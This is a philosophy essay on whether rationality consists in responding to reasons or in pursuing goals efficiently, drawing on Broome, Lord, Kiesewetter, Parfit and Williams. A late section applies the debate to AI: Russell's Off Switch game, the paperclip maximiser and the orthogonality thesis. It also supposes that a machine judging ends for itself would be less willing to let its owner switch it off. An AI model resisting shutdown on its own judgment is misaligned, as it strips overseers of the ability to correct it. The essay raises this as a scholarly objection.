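Broome's main objection, which he calls the "quick objection", would apply even if Lord had the right account of possession. Broome argues that a person's rationality depends only on her mind, or, in philosophers' terms, supervenes on it. If her other mental properties are the same in two situations, she is equally rational in both. But whether she does what her reasons require also depends on the world outside her mind, so Broome concludes that being rational and responding correctly to reasons are different properties.

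He gives the example of a woman who ought to insure her house. She completes the form and pays the premium, but the small print covers only roofs of slate, tiles or metal, and hers is cedar. There is never a fire, so she never finds out. If her roof had been slate, her mind would have been exactly the same and she would have insured the house. She is equally rational either way, but she does what she ought to do only if the roof is slate.

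Lord replies that rationality does not depend only on the mind. In his example, someone intends to drink a glass of petrol that she takes for gin, and she does not read a card on the counter identifying its contents. Lord thinks she is irrational, because she is in a position to know that the glass contains petrol. Broome points out that she would also have ignored the card if the glass had contained gin. Ignoring it is a failure of rationality in both cases or in neither, so Lord has not found a difference in rationality between two identical minds. According to Schmidt, Lord also concedes that a person could be less rational than her double merely because something had systematically deceived her. Schmidt compares this to moral luck, in which blame depends on matters outside a person's control, and the concession is awkward for anyone who ties irrationality to blame.

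Kiesewetter agrees with Broome that rationality depends only on the mind, but argues that what reasons require does too. He imagines two detectives, each hunting a murderer in the woods. Goodsmith sees someone disappear behind a tree. Badsmith has an experience exactly like hers, but nobody is there. The fact that someone disappeared behind the tree is a reason for Goodsmith to believe that the murderer is hiding there. Badsmith cannot have this reason, since in her case nobody disappeared behind the tree.

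Kiesewetter calls his solution the "backup view". Suppose a person's experience supports some claim, and the claim, if true, would be a decisive reason for a belief. Then the way things appear to her is also a decisive reason for that belief. So Badsmith's experience gives her a decisive reason to believe that the murderer is behind the tree, just as the fact gives Goodsmith one. Their reasons differ, but each must hold that belief to respond correctly.

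Broome objects that this seems to give the fact no weight. Goodsmith has the same appearance as Badsmith and the fact as well, so if the fact had weight, her reasons should be stronger. Kiesewetter answers that one reason does not always add to another. If a neighbour reports seeing people shopping in the grocery store, her report is a reason to believe that the store is open, and so is the fact that people were shopping. But the two do not add up, because the report matters only as evidence of the shopping. The fact still has weight, because it can be balanced against opposing evidence.

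Broome also alters the case so that both detectives know that nobody except the murderer could be nearby, and both have received a fairly reliable report that he was recently in a distant city. The fact that someone went behind the tree proves to Goodsmith that the murderer is there, while Badsmith has only the appearance of someone, which may not outweigh the report. Kiesewetter replies that a report strong enough to make Badsmith doubt her eyes should make Goodsmith doubt hers too, in which case the fact that someone went behind the tree is no longer available to Goodsmith as a reason. This seems right, because Goodsmith cannot tell that her experience is the accurate one.

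Kiesewetter also gives an argument that does not start from the nature of rationality. In the example, someone has promised to do either A or B. She knows that one of them will kill an innocent person, but not which. She could instead do C, which would break the promise but kill nobody. For illustration, suppose that killing counts as −10 and breaking a promise as −1.

| Option | If A kills | If B kills | Average, if both are equally likely |
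|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Whichever of the other two options is deadly, the facts favour the remaining one over C. So if all the facts determined what she ought to do, she would know that she ought not to do C, even though C is the only responsible choice. Kiesewetter concludes that what reasons require has to match the agent's information. His example strongly supports leaving out facts the agent cannot know. It is a weaker answer to the insurance case, in which the woman forms the right intention and then, through no fault in her thinking, fails to carry it out.

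For cases of that kind, Kiesewetter suggests that reasons for action may be linked to reasons for intention, so that anyone who fails to respond to the first also fails to respond to the second. If that doesn't work, he would restrict his account to reasons for mental states. Rationality would then require the woman to intend to insure her house, but not to succeed. This restriction protects the account from Broome's example, but responding correctly to reasons for action would no longer be part of being rational.

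### Incoherent whatever the reasons are

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist disagree about which belief he has good reason to hold, and a third person has no opinion, but all three can agree that it is irrational to hold both. Weakness of will, in the sense of believing that one ought to do something without intending to do it, seems irrational in the same way, as does intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary. We can recognise these failures without knowing anything about the person's reasons, which suggests that they are not failures to respond to reasons.

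Many philosophers reject the reply that intending an end creates a reason to take the means. The encyclopedia illustrates why with an example adapted from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this would take a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but if the incoherence were a failure to respond to a reason, Jo would have acquired a strong reason to attack Jay with a cleaver just by deciding to kill him violently. Darwall concluded that there is a separate requirement of coherence, which creates no reason to use the cleaver. Broome formulates such requirements so that a person can meet them by giving up any of the conflicting attitudes, such as Jo's intention to kill Jay.

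Lord objects that such a requirement makes every way of becoming coherent equally good. A parent might intend to provide for her children and know that she has to earn money to do so, but not intend to earn any. She would become coherent if she stopped intending to provide for them, but that seems less rational than deciding to earn the money.

Lord and Kiesewetter try to explain incoherence by reasons alone. They propose what Fogal and Worsnip call the "Guarantee Hypothesis": whenever someone's attitudes are incoherent in one of the familiar ways, her reasons fail to support at least one of them. This is plausible for two contradictory beliefs, since evidence cannot sufficiently support both a statement and its denial. The hypothesis is harder to defend for larger sets of beliefs. Nozick's historian has good evidence for every statement in her book and good evidence that the book contains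 an error. Defenders of the hypothesis would have to find a belief that her evidence does not support, or agree with Nozick that such inconsistency can be rational.

The hypothesis meets its hardest test in a case about ordinary means and ends. Someone intends to go to the supermarket and believes that she has to cycle there, but she does not intend to cycle. Lord's derivation covers the first three of these possibilities:

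- Her reasons decisively support both the trip and the belief that she has to cycle. Then they decisively support cycling, and her mistake is that she does not intend to cycle.
- Her reasons decisively oppose the trip, perhaps because she is ill. Then her mistake is intending to go.
- Her evidence does not support the belief that she has to cycle, perhaps because she has just read a bus timetable. Then her mistake is the belief.
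- She has good enough reasons to go and good enough reasons to stay at home, and her evidence shows that cycling is the only way to get there.

In the last case, each attitude seems acceptable by itself. She is allowed to intend the trip, and her belief is correct. She also seems allowed not to cycle, since she is allowed to stay at home. But the combination is incoherent, so the derivation has not explained what is wrong with it.

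Lord recognises this problem. Some philosophers have suggested that intending the trip adds a small reason in its favour, which tips the balance, but he answers that a small reason does not always do so. For example, someone who could reasonably become either a philosopher or a lawyer may still be free to choose either when a law firm offers a $500 signing bonus. Lord proposes instead that an intention strengthens the reasons a person already has for taking the means. He compares this to the last day of an exhibition, which strengthens a person's existing reasons to see the pictures without adding a new one. On this view, once she intends to go to the supermarket, her reasons to cycle become decisive, so her mistake is failing to intend to cycle. She can still give up the trip, because the intention does not strengthen her reasons for going. Jo's intention does not create a reason to use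 a cleaver, because Jo had none for it to strengthen.

This gives the right result only if the strengthening always makes the reasons decisive, and Lord offers only a sketch of why it should. He argues that the person's reasons to cycle fall short of being decisive only because she has not yet made up her mind. But whatever made it reasonable to stay at home is still there after she decides, as Lord accepts when he allows her to cancel the trip. He therefore has to explain why it no longer counts in favour of leaving the bicycle at home. The natural answer is that she cannot coherently intend the trip without intending to cycle. If so, coherence explains why the reasons are decisive, but Lord needed the decisive reasons to explain coherence.

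Lord expects the same approach to cover weakness of will, but he does not work through the case. In an example that Fogal and Worsnip use for another purpose, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought not to help Jim, a runaway slave, to escape, but he intends to help him. If Huck's evidence does not support his belief, then he fails to respond correctly to his reasons in holding it. But his evidence might support it, if everyone he trusts has told him since childhood that helping a slave escape is wrong. If his reasons also support helping Jim, then neither his belief nor his intention goes against his reasons, yet he is incoherent. To maintain that responding correctly to reasons guarantees coherence, one would have to hold either that Huck's reasons in this case rule out helping Jim or that evidence can never support a false belief about what one ought to do, and neither claim is easy to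 accept.

### Two kinds of rationality

Fogal and Worsnip reject the Guarantee Hypothesis and argue that it would not be enough even if it were true. Tom believes that he is Superman but also that he can't fly. The hypothesis correctly implies that at least one of his beliefs lacks support, since he has no good evidence that he is Superman. But that belief would be a mistake whether or not he believed he could fly, so the hypothesis accounts for only one of the two faults he seems to have. It also cannot explain any sense in which his brother Tim, who is equally deluded but consistent, is more rational than Tom.

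Lord considers a principle that would reveal the second fault. It holds that if rationality requires something, it also requires whatever follows from it. Anyone who met every requirement on her individual attitudes would be coherent, so rationality would also require coherence, and Tom would break that requirement too. But Lord does not endorse the principle, because he thinks it causes many problems. A more promising reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Kiesewetter's book, defines structural irrationality as having a combination of attitudes that a person's reasons could not fully support in any situation. Tom has such a combination and Tim does not. Fogal and Worsnip accept that this would explain the difference between the brothers. But they point out that there are still two kinds of irrationality on this account, even if one is defined in terms of the other,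 and that it works only if the Guarantee Hypothesis is true.

Fogal and Worsnip conclude that substantive rationality consists, roughly, in responding to the reasons one's evidence provides, but that structural rationality does not consist in responding to reasons of any kind. Tom's incoherence doesn't come from ignoring the facts or his evidence, since both support his belief that he can't fly. The only remaining candidates are the reasons a person would have if her beliefs were true. These explain why some combinations of attitudes are incoherent, such as intending to do what one believes one ought not to do. But they don't explain why it is incoherent to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, because preferences are not beliefs. Nor do they explain why it is incoherent to be 60% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't.

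Huck's case shows that the explanation can fail even where a belief is involved. If his belief were true, he would have a reason to abandon his plan to help Jim. But he can also become coherent by keeping the plan and giving up the belief. If structural rationality allows this, it does not consist in doing what his beliefs favour.

The two kinds of rationality can also conflict over a single choice, as they do for the person in a mechanic's garage who mistakes obvious petrol for the gin and tonic she wants. Her evidence makes it irrational for her to intend to drink it, but her belief and desire make it irrational for her not to. Weighing reasons from evidence against reasons from belief on a single scale could not explain why both choices seem irrational, whether or not one side outweighed the other.

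Ralph Wedgwood argues that the distinction disappears if every conflict with one's evidence counts as incoherence. Fogal and Worsnip respond with an example of two people who, in August 2020, are 95% confident that Joe Biden will be the next president, though their evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. One overestimates the evidence, while the other recognizes that it doesn't justify 95% confidence but remains 95% confident anyway. Only the second person's attitudes conflict with each other, so a theory that calls both people incoherent needs another word for this difference.

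Fogal and Worsnip also reject Broome's view that rationality is only coherence. A flat-earther's beliefs may all fit together, but most people would still call him irrational. Broome replies that in ordinary English "rational" has never referred to responding to reasons. But in making this argument, he says there is nothing irrational about a particular false belief, because good evidence supports it. Fogal and Worsnip point out that he is using "irrational" in the sense he rejects.

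### How much of rationality depends on reasons

Suppose a flat-earther has worked out his theory so carefully that none of his attitudes conflict, and no evidence would ever change his mind. On Broome's view, the flat-earther may be fully rational, so sensitivity to reasons is separate from rationality. The two are still connected, because rationality requires people to intend whatever they believe they ought to do. But this is sensitivity only to their own opinions about their reasons, which may be wrong. On Fogal and Worsnip's view, the flat-earther is structurally rational but substantively irrational, so sensitivity to reasons is one part of rationality. This view fits the cases best because it explains what is wrong with the flat-earther, which Broome cannot do, and what is wrong with the woman who won't cycle to the supermarket, which Lord can explain only by appealing to coherence.

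Kiesewetter holds that the flat-earther is irrational because his evidence requires him to believe that the earth is round, and that rationality consists wholly in meeting such requirements. But on Kiesewetter's simple definition, someone could meet them without being sensitive to reasons. A doctor who prescribed and held beliefs out of habit would count as rational if all her prescriptions and beliefs happened to be what her reasons required. Lord would not count her as rational, since he requires people to respond because of their reasons. Of these views, his most clearly makes sensitivity to reasons the whole of rationality. It also has the strange implication that a person with no sensitivity to reasons would possess no reasons, and so could never be irrational for ignoring them.

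## Is it enough to pursue one's goals efficiently?

Economists and decision theorists usually define rationality without mentioning reasons. In *Practical Reason and Preference*, Morris and Ripstein describe the traditional theory, on which people act rationally if they act effectively to achieve their ends, given their beliefs. The ends must form a consistent ranking, and the beliefs must assign probabilities to whatever might affect the result. The theory sets no further standard for the ends, so someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger counts as rational if he acts on that preference efficiently.

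The view that rationality consists only in pursuing one's goals efficiently is the strongest rival to the view that it consists in responding correctly to reasons. It is precise, and hardly anyone denies that choosing bad means to one's ends is a fault. Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory because every account of rationality includes it. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires anything more.

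### Expected utility

A farmer has to decide whether to harvest her wheat today or wait a week for it to ripen. Waiting will give her a better crop if the week is dry, but rain would ruin it. A utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is its expected value, with the worth of each outcome measured in utilities:

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first possible outcome if she does A, u₁ is the utility of that outcome, and so on. With invented numbers, her choice looks like this:

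| Act | Dry week (70%) | Rain (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest today | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |

She should wait. If the chance of rain rises to 50%, waiting has an expected utility of only 50, and she should harvest today.

Now suppose she hates her landlord, who takes a share of the crop, and she wants the crop to fail. For her, a ruined crop is worth 100, a ripe one 0 and an early harvest 40. With a 30% chance of rain, waiting has an expected utility of 30, so she should harvest today. With a 50% chance, she should wait. Both choices are the opposite of what she should have done before, but on this theory she is just as rational.

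In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's preferences. Give the ripe crop 100 and the ruined crop 0, and ask the farmer what chance of a ripe crop, with ruin as the alternative, would be exactly as good as an early harvest. If she answers 60%, the early harvest gets 60. The method works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

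- She can compare any two options, so that she either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she prefers a gamble with A as a prize to the same gamble with B in its place.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can then assign utilities so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Philosophers call this a representation theorem, because it shows that numbers can represent her preferences.

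The theorem does not show that the farmer calculates anything. The early harvest's utility of 60 follows from her preferences and need not explain them. She may have decided by thinking about her debts, copying a neighbour or relying on an ache in her knee. The same numbers represent her preferences in each case, so we cannot tell from them whether she treated anything as a reason.

Some theorists also define preference by choice, so whatever a person chooses is what she prefers. According to an objection in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, decision theory then requires only consistency, which cannot restrict what someone does in a new situation. A farmer who has never faced a locust swarm could do anything and still count as doing what she preferred.

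### Rational agents without reasons

Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted this conception of rationality. According to Knoks and Slavkovik's *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the field classically defines an intelligent agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it to achieve a goal. In reinforcement learning, the goal is expressed as a numerical reward, and the agent learns by trial and error which action in each state brings the most total reward. Knoks and Slavkovik write that such agents are rational in the narrow sense of being efficient at achieving specified goals.

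A simple robot vacuum cleaner might store a table with a row for each combination of battery level and position, listing an estimate of the total future reward for every possible move. When the battery is low, the robot moves towards the charger because that move has the highest estimate. If the estimates are accurate, the robot maximises expected reward. Someone who plugs in her phone because the battery is low takes the low battery to count in favour of plugging it in, whereas the battery level in the robot's table is only part of a row's label. A more complicated system might also represent reasons, but it could meet this definition of a rational agent without doing so.

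Knoks and Slavkovik consider a choice between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. They argue that any sensible description of the choice needs a standard for judging the actions and a way to separate morally relevant features, such as people dying for want of a doctor, from irrelevant ones, such as the doctors' average height. A reward of 10 for donating and 2 for the ticket supplies a standard but doesn't show which features matter. The numbers would be the same if the designer had rewarded donations because most doctors have brown eyes. A person who donated for that reason would have done the right thing for the wrong reason.

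Many designers treat moral goodness as one more goal to put into the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik find this approach sensible but very general, and turn to theories of reasons and value for a way to judge the many designs it has inspired. They also point out that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision except that it maximised the reward.

Researchers use expected utility to model people too, usually with some allowance for mistakes. In a common model, the probability that someone makes a choice c depends on its expected utility:

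P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose a rater compares two answers from a language model, which are worth 1 and 0 to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she picks the better answer about 73% of the time, and if β is 3, about 95%.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such choices can reveal little. Reversing the sign of both β and the utilities leaves the formula unchanged, so a person who reliably picks what she likes will make the same choices as a person with the opposite tastes who reliably picks what she dislikes. The model also leaves out the rater's reasons. One rater may prefer an answer because it is true and another because it flatters her, and the same utilities could represent both.

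### What preferences rest on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They dispute, among other things, the assumption that a rational agent can compare everything. In the earlier example, a person could reasonably become either a philosopher or a lawyer, and a $500 signing bonus from the law firm doesn't settle her choice. She prefers neither career, but she isn't indifferent between them either, because then the bonus would have settled her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preference and indifference as basic to the logic of preference. Her attitude is neither of these, and no single utility function can represent it.

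Defenders of the theory reply that gaps like this can cost her money. She might swap the law job with the bonus for the philosophy job, then swap that for the law job without the bonus. She would be $500 worse off, though she never took a job she liked less than the one she had. But she can protect herself by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require globally coherent preferences, and suggest building artificial systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. A Humean could accept this, since a person with incomplete preferences can still pursue her goals efficiently.

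Their other, deeper criticism is that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable, or how reasons shape them. People often construct their preferences from reasons and values, as when someone turns down a job because the work would be dishonest. The Humean can answer that this preference derives from a more basic one for honest work, and that the theory already covers changes in derived preferences. If the person learns that the work is honest after all, the job's expected utility goes up. But the theory still has no means of criticising the basic preferences.

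### Nozick's conditions

In the fifth chapter of *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick tried to say what would make a preference itself rational. He listed 23 conditions, starting with those of expected utility theory or something like them. Others ask for more:

- Other things being equal, a person should want whatever she needs in order to make choices at all, such as being alive. Preferring to be dead for no reason is irrational.
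- If she prefers one thing to another for no reason, she should be willing to reverse the preference for a small gain.
- She should not have a goal that she knows she has no way of achieving.

Nozick's condition about small gains makes reasons part of his theory. A man may prefer the left side of the bus to the right without being able to say why. Nozick allows this, but he considers the man irrational if he keeps the preference without a reason when he could benefit from changing it.

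A Humean can accept much of this. Staying alive is a means to almost everything, so most people's goals already support it. A Humean can also accept the demand for reasons, because every chain of reasons ends somewhere. If someone says she avoids the dentist because of how the drill feels, the Humean will reply that the feeling is a reason only because she dislikes it. The condition would then require only that her minor preferences serve her deeper ones. Someone with terrible goals can also meet every condition. The madman who wants a nuclear war could have consistent preferences, look after his health, choose an achievable plan and trace each step to his hatred of humanity. Nozick saw his conditions as only a small step beyond Hume.

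Nozick also helped to show that it can be unclear what pursuing a goal efficiently requires. In 1969 he published a problem invented by the physicist William Newcomb. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected you to take it alone, and nothing if he expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box can expect about $990,000, and people who take both can expect about $11,000. Yet your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking both gives you $1,000 more either way. As Hacking explained in his review, Nozick proposed weighing the two arguments against each other and leaving the weights to the person who is choosing. She cannot derive those weights from her desire for as much money as possible, so she needs some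 other basis for choosing them.

### Pain on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man whose goals seem irrational in themselves. He cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. Given a choice between a painful operation on Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

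His preferences can satisfy expected utility theory. In advance, he gives the agony on Tuesday a utility of 0 and the discomfort on Wednesday a utility of −1, so he chooses the agony. He may even satisfy Nozick's demand for reasons, because he can explain his choice by saying that the other operation would hurt on Wednesday. But he cannot say why pain on a Tuesday should count for nothing. Parfit concluded that the man is irrational, since the day a pain will come is no reason to care less about it.

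One Humean reply is that the man defeats his own purposes over time. On Monday he gladly accepts agony on Tuesday to avoid discomfort on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he would give up a great deal to reverse that choice. But people can change their minds without being irrational, and this reply does not explain why the mistake lies in his attitude on Monday rather than the one on Tuesday.

Sharon Street argued more boldly in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the man seems irrational because readers picture a confused human being, and that this impression fades once they imagine in detail a creature for whom the pattern is fully coherent. On her view, the man makes no mistake on Monday when he chooses agony over discomfort because the agony will fall on a Tuesday. That is hard to believe of anyone who will feel the agony as we do, though intuitions about a mind so different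 from ours may be unreliable.

### Can a reason leave someone unmoved?

Bernard Williams gave the Humean side an argument that does not depend on such cases. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he claimed that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has. These include her loyalties and ideals as well as her desires, and deliberation can correct her false beliefs, so someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. Williams called these reasons internal. He denied that there are external reasons, which would apply to a person whatever her motivations were.

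Williams argued that if a consideration is a reason for someone, it must be possible for her to act because of it, and it would then help to explain her action. But if it connects with nothing she cares about and no deliberation could change that, it could never move her, so it could not explain anything she did. He concluded that it is not a reason for her.

He applied this to a man who mistreats his wife and would go on doing so however well he deliberated. In his view, we can say that it would be better if the man behaved differently, but not that the man has a reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar threat to morality. If rationality is only instrumental, someone is not irrational to refuse to act morally when doing so would not serve her ends.

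In *Normativity*, Parfit replies that Williams confuses whether a consideration favours an action with whether it will move anyone. When Williams asks what external reasons would do to a fanatical Nazi, Parfit answers that they need not do anything to him, just as his acts can be wrong even if their wrongness has no effect on him. When people judge that others have reasons, he writes, they are aiming at truth, not influence. Williams also thinks that a man who needs medicine to protect his health, but would not care about his future however carefully he deliberated, has no reason to take it. Parfit disagrees, because he thinks the man has reasons to care about his future and that his failure to care cannot cancel them.

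The disagreement depends on what counts as sound deliberation. For Williams, this means getting the facts right, imagining the outcomes and working out how to combine one's aims. If it also meant recognising the wife's misery as a reason and being moved by it, the husband would have an internal reason to stop, because he would stop if he deliberated soundly. Williams can't accept this addition, because his view would then no longer exclude most of what it now excludes. Parfit would need to show that there are such reasons before assuming that sound deliberation includes responding to them. He admits that he can't explain what makes suffering bad in more basic terms, and compares this with time and necessity, which nobody can explain in other terms either.

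Even if Parfit is right that the husband has a reason to stop, it does not follow that he is irrational. On Lord's account, he possesses that reason only if he is disposed to treat his wife's misery as a reason to stop, and he has no such disposition.

### Machines that assess their ends

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that machines too should respond to reasons for having one end rather than another. They begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises what he calls the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. A designer who leaves something out of the objective may get an unwanted result, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's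 objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

He supports this with a game called the Off Switch. In an example with invented numbers, a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it asks first, and the owner switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 6. So the machine has an incentive to ask her and to let her switch it off. If it were certain what she wanted, it would gain nothing by asking.

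Wright and Sparks welcome this but think Russell should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. Russell would call a machine intelligent if it found out what its owner wanted and did it efficiently. Wright and Sparks think that even a machine that satisfies people's preferences well isn't really intelligent unless it does what there is good reason to do. They allow that machines may never have the freedom that Kant thought morality requires. But they think that if machines aimed to respond to reasons, it would be clearer why and how machines should be uncertain about ends. Presumably such a machine would be unsure what is worth wanting, and not just what its owner wants.

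A Humean would ask what standard the machine should use to judge ends. If its designers tell it to judge them by how much suffering they prevent, then preventing suffering is another end, which the machine pursues without assessing it. If they give it no standard, it has no basis for judging. Wright and Sparks could answer that people are in the same position and still revise their ends, by comparing cases and looking for principles as Nozick's judge does. A practical objection is that a machine that judged ends for itself would have less reason to let its owner stop it when it was confident that she was wrong. Russell's machine lets her stop it because she is the authority on what she wants.

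### Rational and capable

The view that a machine with pointless ends isn't really intelligent seems to conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might plan far better than any human. If rationality requires responding to reasons, and there are strong reasons against turning the world into paperclips, one might infer that no such machine could exist.

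The inference fails because Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows that Parfit's man may be irrational in some fuller sense, but the man could still be an excellent planner who arranges for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays. Calling someone rational in the fuller sense is an appraisal, while calling her capable is a prediction about what she will manage to do. Efficiency in a wide range of tasks is enough to make a machine capable, and a machine that is irrational in the fuller sense may be no less likely to get its paperclips. But efficiency is not enough to make the machine rational in that sense, unless Street is right that the man who chooses agony makes no mistake.

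To infer that a very capable machine would have good goals, one would have to show three things:

1. There are reasons for and against goals, whatever an agent happens to want.
2. An agent that becomes capable enough will recognise those reasons.
3. Recognising them will lead it to change its goals.

Williams rejects the first claim. Parfit accepts it, but he does not think that recognising a reason guarantees acting on it. In his example, someone in a burning building may conclude that he should jump to save his life, but fail to jump if he is irrational. So both philosophers can accept the orthogonality thesis.

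A machine that ignored its evidence would predict and plan badly, so a capable machine must mostly believe what its evidence supports, at least about matters that affect its goals. The reasons view and the demand for efficiency therefore overlap more in what they require of beliefs than of goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider expected utility theory only weakly informative even for predicting what artificial systems will do. One can find a utility function to fit almost any behaviour by giving the highest utility to whatever the system does, so even a machine that never moves could count as maximising something. Knowing that a machine maximises expected utility therefore helps little in predicting its behaviour unless one also knows what it is trying to achieve.

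## What does it take to act on a good justification?

A person can do what she has good reason to do without doing it for that reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper has a moral reason for this, since overcharging the child would cheat her, but he does it because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant concluded that his action has no moral worth, the value an action has when the agent deserves moral credit for it. The shopkeeper does act on a justification of a sort, because protecting his business is a good reason to charge fair prices. But he might overcharge a child if he were sure she would never tell anyone.

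Similarly, a person can have a good justification for a belief but hold it for another reason. A juror might learn that the defendant's fingerprints were on the safe and that a camera filmed him leaving the bank. This evidence supports a guilty verdict, but she believes he is guilty because he is a foreigner, and would have believed it without any evidence. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, say that she has propositional justification, meaning good grounds for her belief, but not doxastic justification, because she does not base her belief on those grounds. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, gives an example that does not involve prejudice, in which a woman has bought nearly all the tickets in a raffle but believes she will win because she dreamed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally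 think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, but that this is not enough to justify it.

To act on a sound justification, a person has to be moved by it. It is less obvious that she also needs the capacity to respond to reasons as reasons, since a consideration might move her in some simpler way.

### Reasons as causes

Suppose the juror admits that the fingerprints are strong evidence but still convicts from prejudice. She knows the evidence and believes what it supports, but the evidence is not her reason for believing it. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that such cases lack causation, because the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action. He wrote about action, and took a reason to be a desire or similar attitude together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

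In *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, Blake-Turner illustrates the argument with an umbrella. He has several reasons to bring it: it is raining, the umbrella complements his outfit, and it makes a decent walking stick. If he brings it only because it complements his outfit, something must distinguish that reason from the others. The obvious candidate is that this reason caused him to bring the umbrella.

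Kieran Setiya accepts this for action but not for belief. He thinks that believing something for a reason is just believing it while also believing that the reason is evidence for it. On this account, the fingerprints are among the juror's reasons for believing the defendant is guilty because she admits they are evidence, even if they had no effect on her. Blake-Turner offers a less extreme counterexample. A driver remembers making a long trip yesterday and then notices that the fuel gauge reads half full. The driver may regard the reading as evidence of the trip but still believe the trip happened only because of the memory.

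Davidson himself saw that causation is not sufficient. In a 1973 paper he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement they favoured, but he did not let go for that reason, and perhaps he did not act at all. Philosophers call such a case a deviant causal chain. Jewell describes one that ends in a belief. Someone hears thunder, becomes nervous, trips, looks up and sees lightning. Thunder is an excellent reason to believe there is lightning, and it caused him to believe it, but he believes it because he saw the flash.

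The problem would remain without the nerves and the stumble. Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, imagines someone who intends to steal his neighbour's lawnmower and believes that he must climb the fence to do it. These attitudes might cause him to intend to climb the fence, but through some bizarre association that could just as well have made him intend to eat a bowl of pasta. He would then have the right intention without having reached it by reasoning.

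Many philosophers now appeal to dispositions. Ernest Sosa imagines a demon who hates to see fragile things hit hard surfaces. When a fragile vase falls to the floor, the demon destroys it with a ray. The vase shatters because it is fragile, but the shattering does not manifest its fragility, since the ray would have shattered a dumbbell too. Lord uses the same distinction in his 2013 account, on which someone acts for a consideration if her action manifests a disposition to act that way when she treats the consideration as a reason. The loosening grip of Davidson's climber manifests only a tendency to lose control when horrified. Blake-Turner worries that the difference between manifesting a disposition and merely behaving in accordance with it may be as hard to explain as the difference the climber example raised. Even so, the comparison with the vase helps, because it suggests that the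 difficulty is not limited to reasons.

### Good reasons used badly

Someone can also act or believe for a reason, with no deviant chain, and be right only by luck. Lord and Sylvan, in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, imagine Sam, who wonders whether Terry took the bus to work. Sam can see Terry's car in the driveway, and the best explanation is that Terry took the bus. But Sam instead reasons that if Terry took the bus, the car is in the driveway, and since the car is there, Terry took the bus. This reasoning is invalid, because the same pattern would let him conclude that a cat is a dog from the facts that dogs are animals and the cat is an animal.

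Now suppose that Terry carpools on Wednesdays, so on those days the car in the driveway is no evidence that she took the bus. Today is Tuesday, and Sam's conclusion is well supported, but he would have drawn the same conclusion from the same fact on a Wednesday. He believes for a reason that happens to be good, but whether it is good makes no difference to what he concludes.

Blake-Turner gives a parallel case about action. Geri is defusing a bomb, and cutting the blue wire defuses bombs of this type. She cuts the wire because it is blue, but she thinks that cutting a blue wire defuses any bomb. She would have cut it even if the bomb had been a type that explodes when someone cuts the blue wire.

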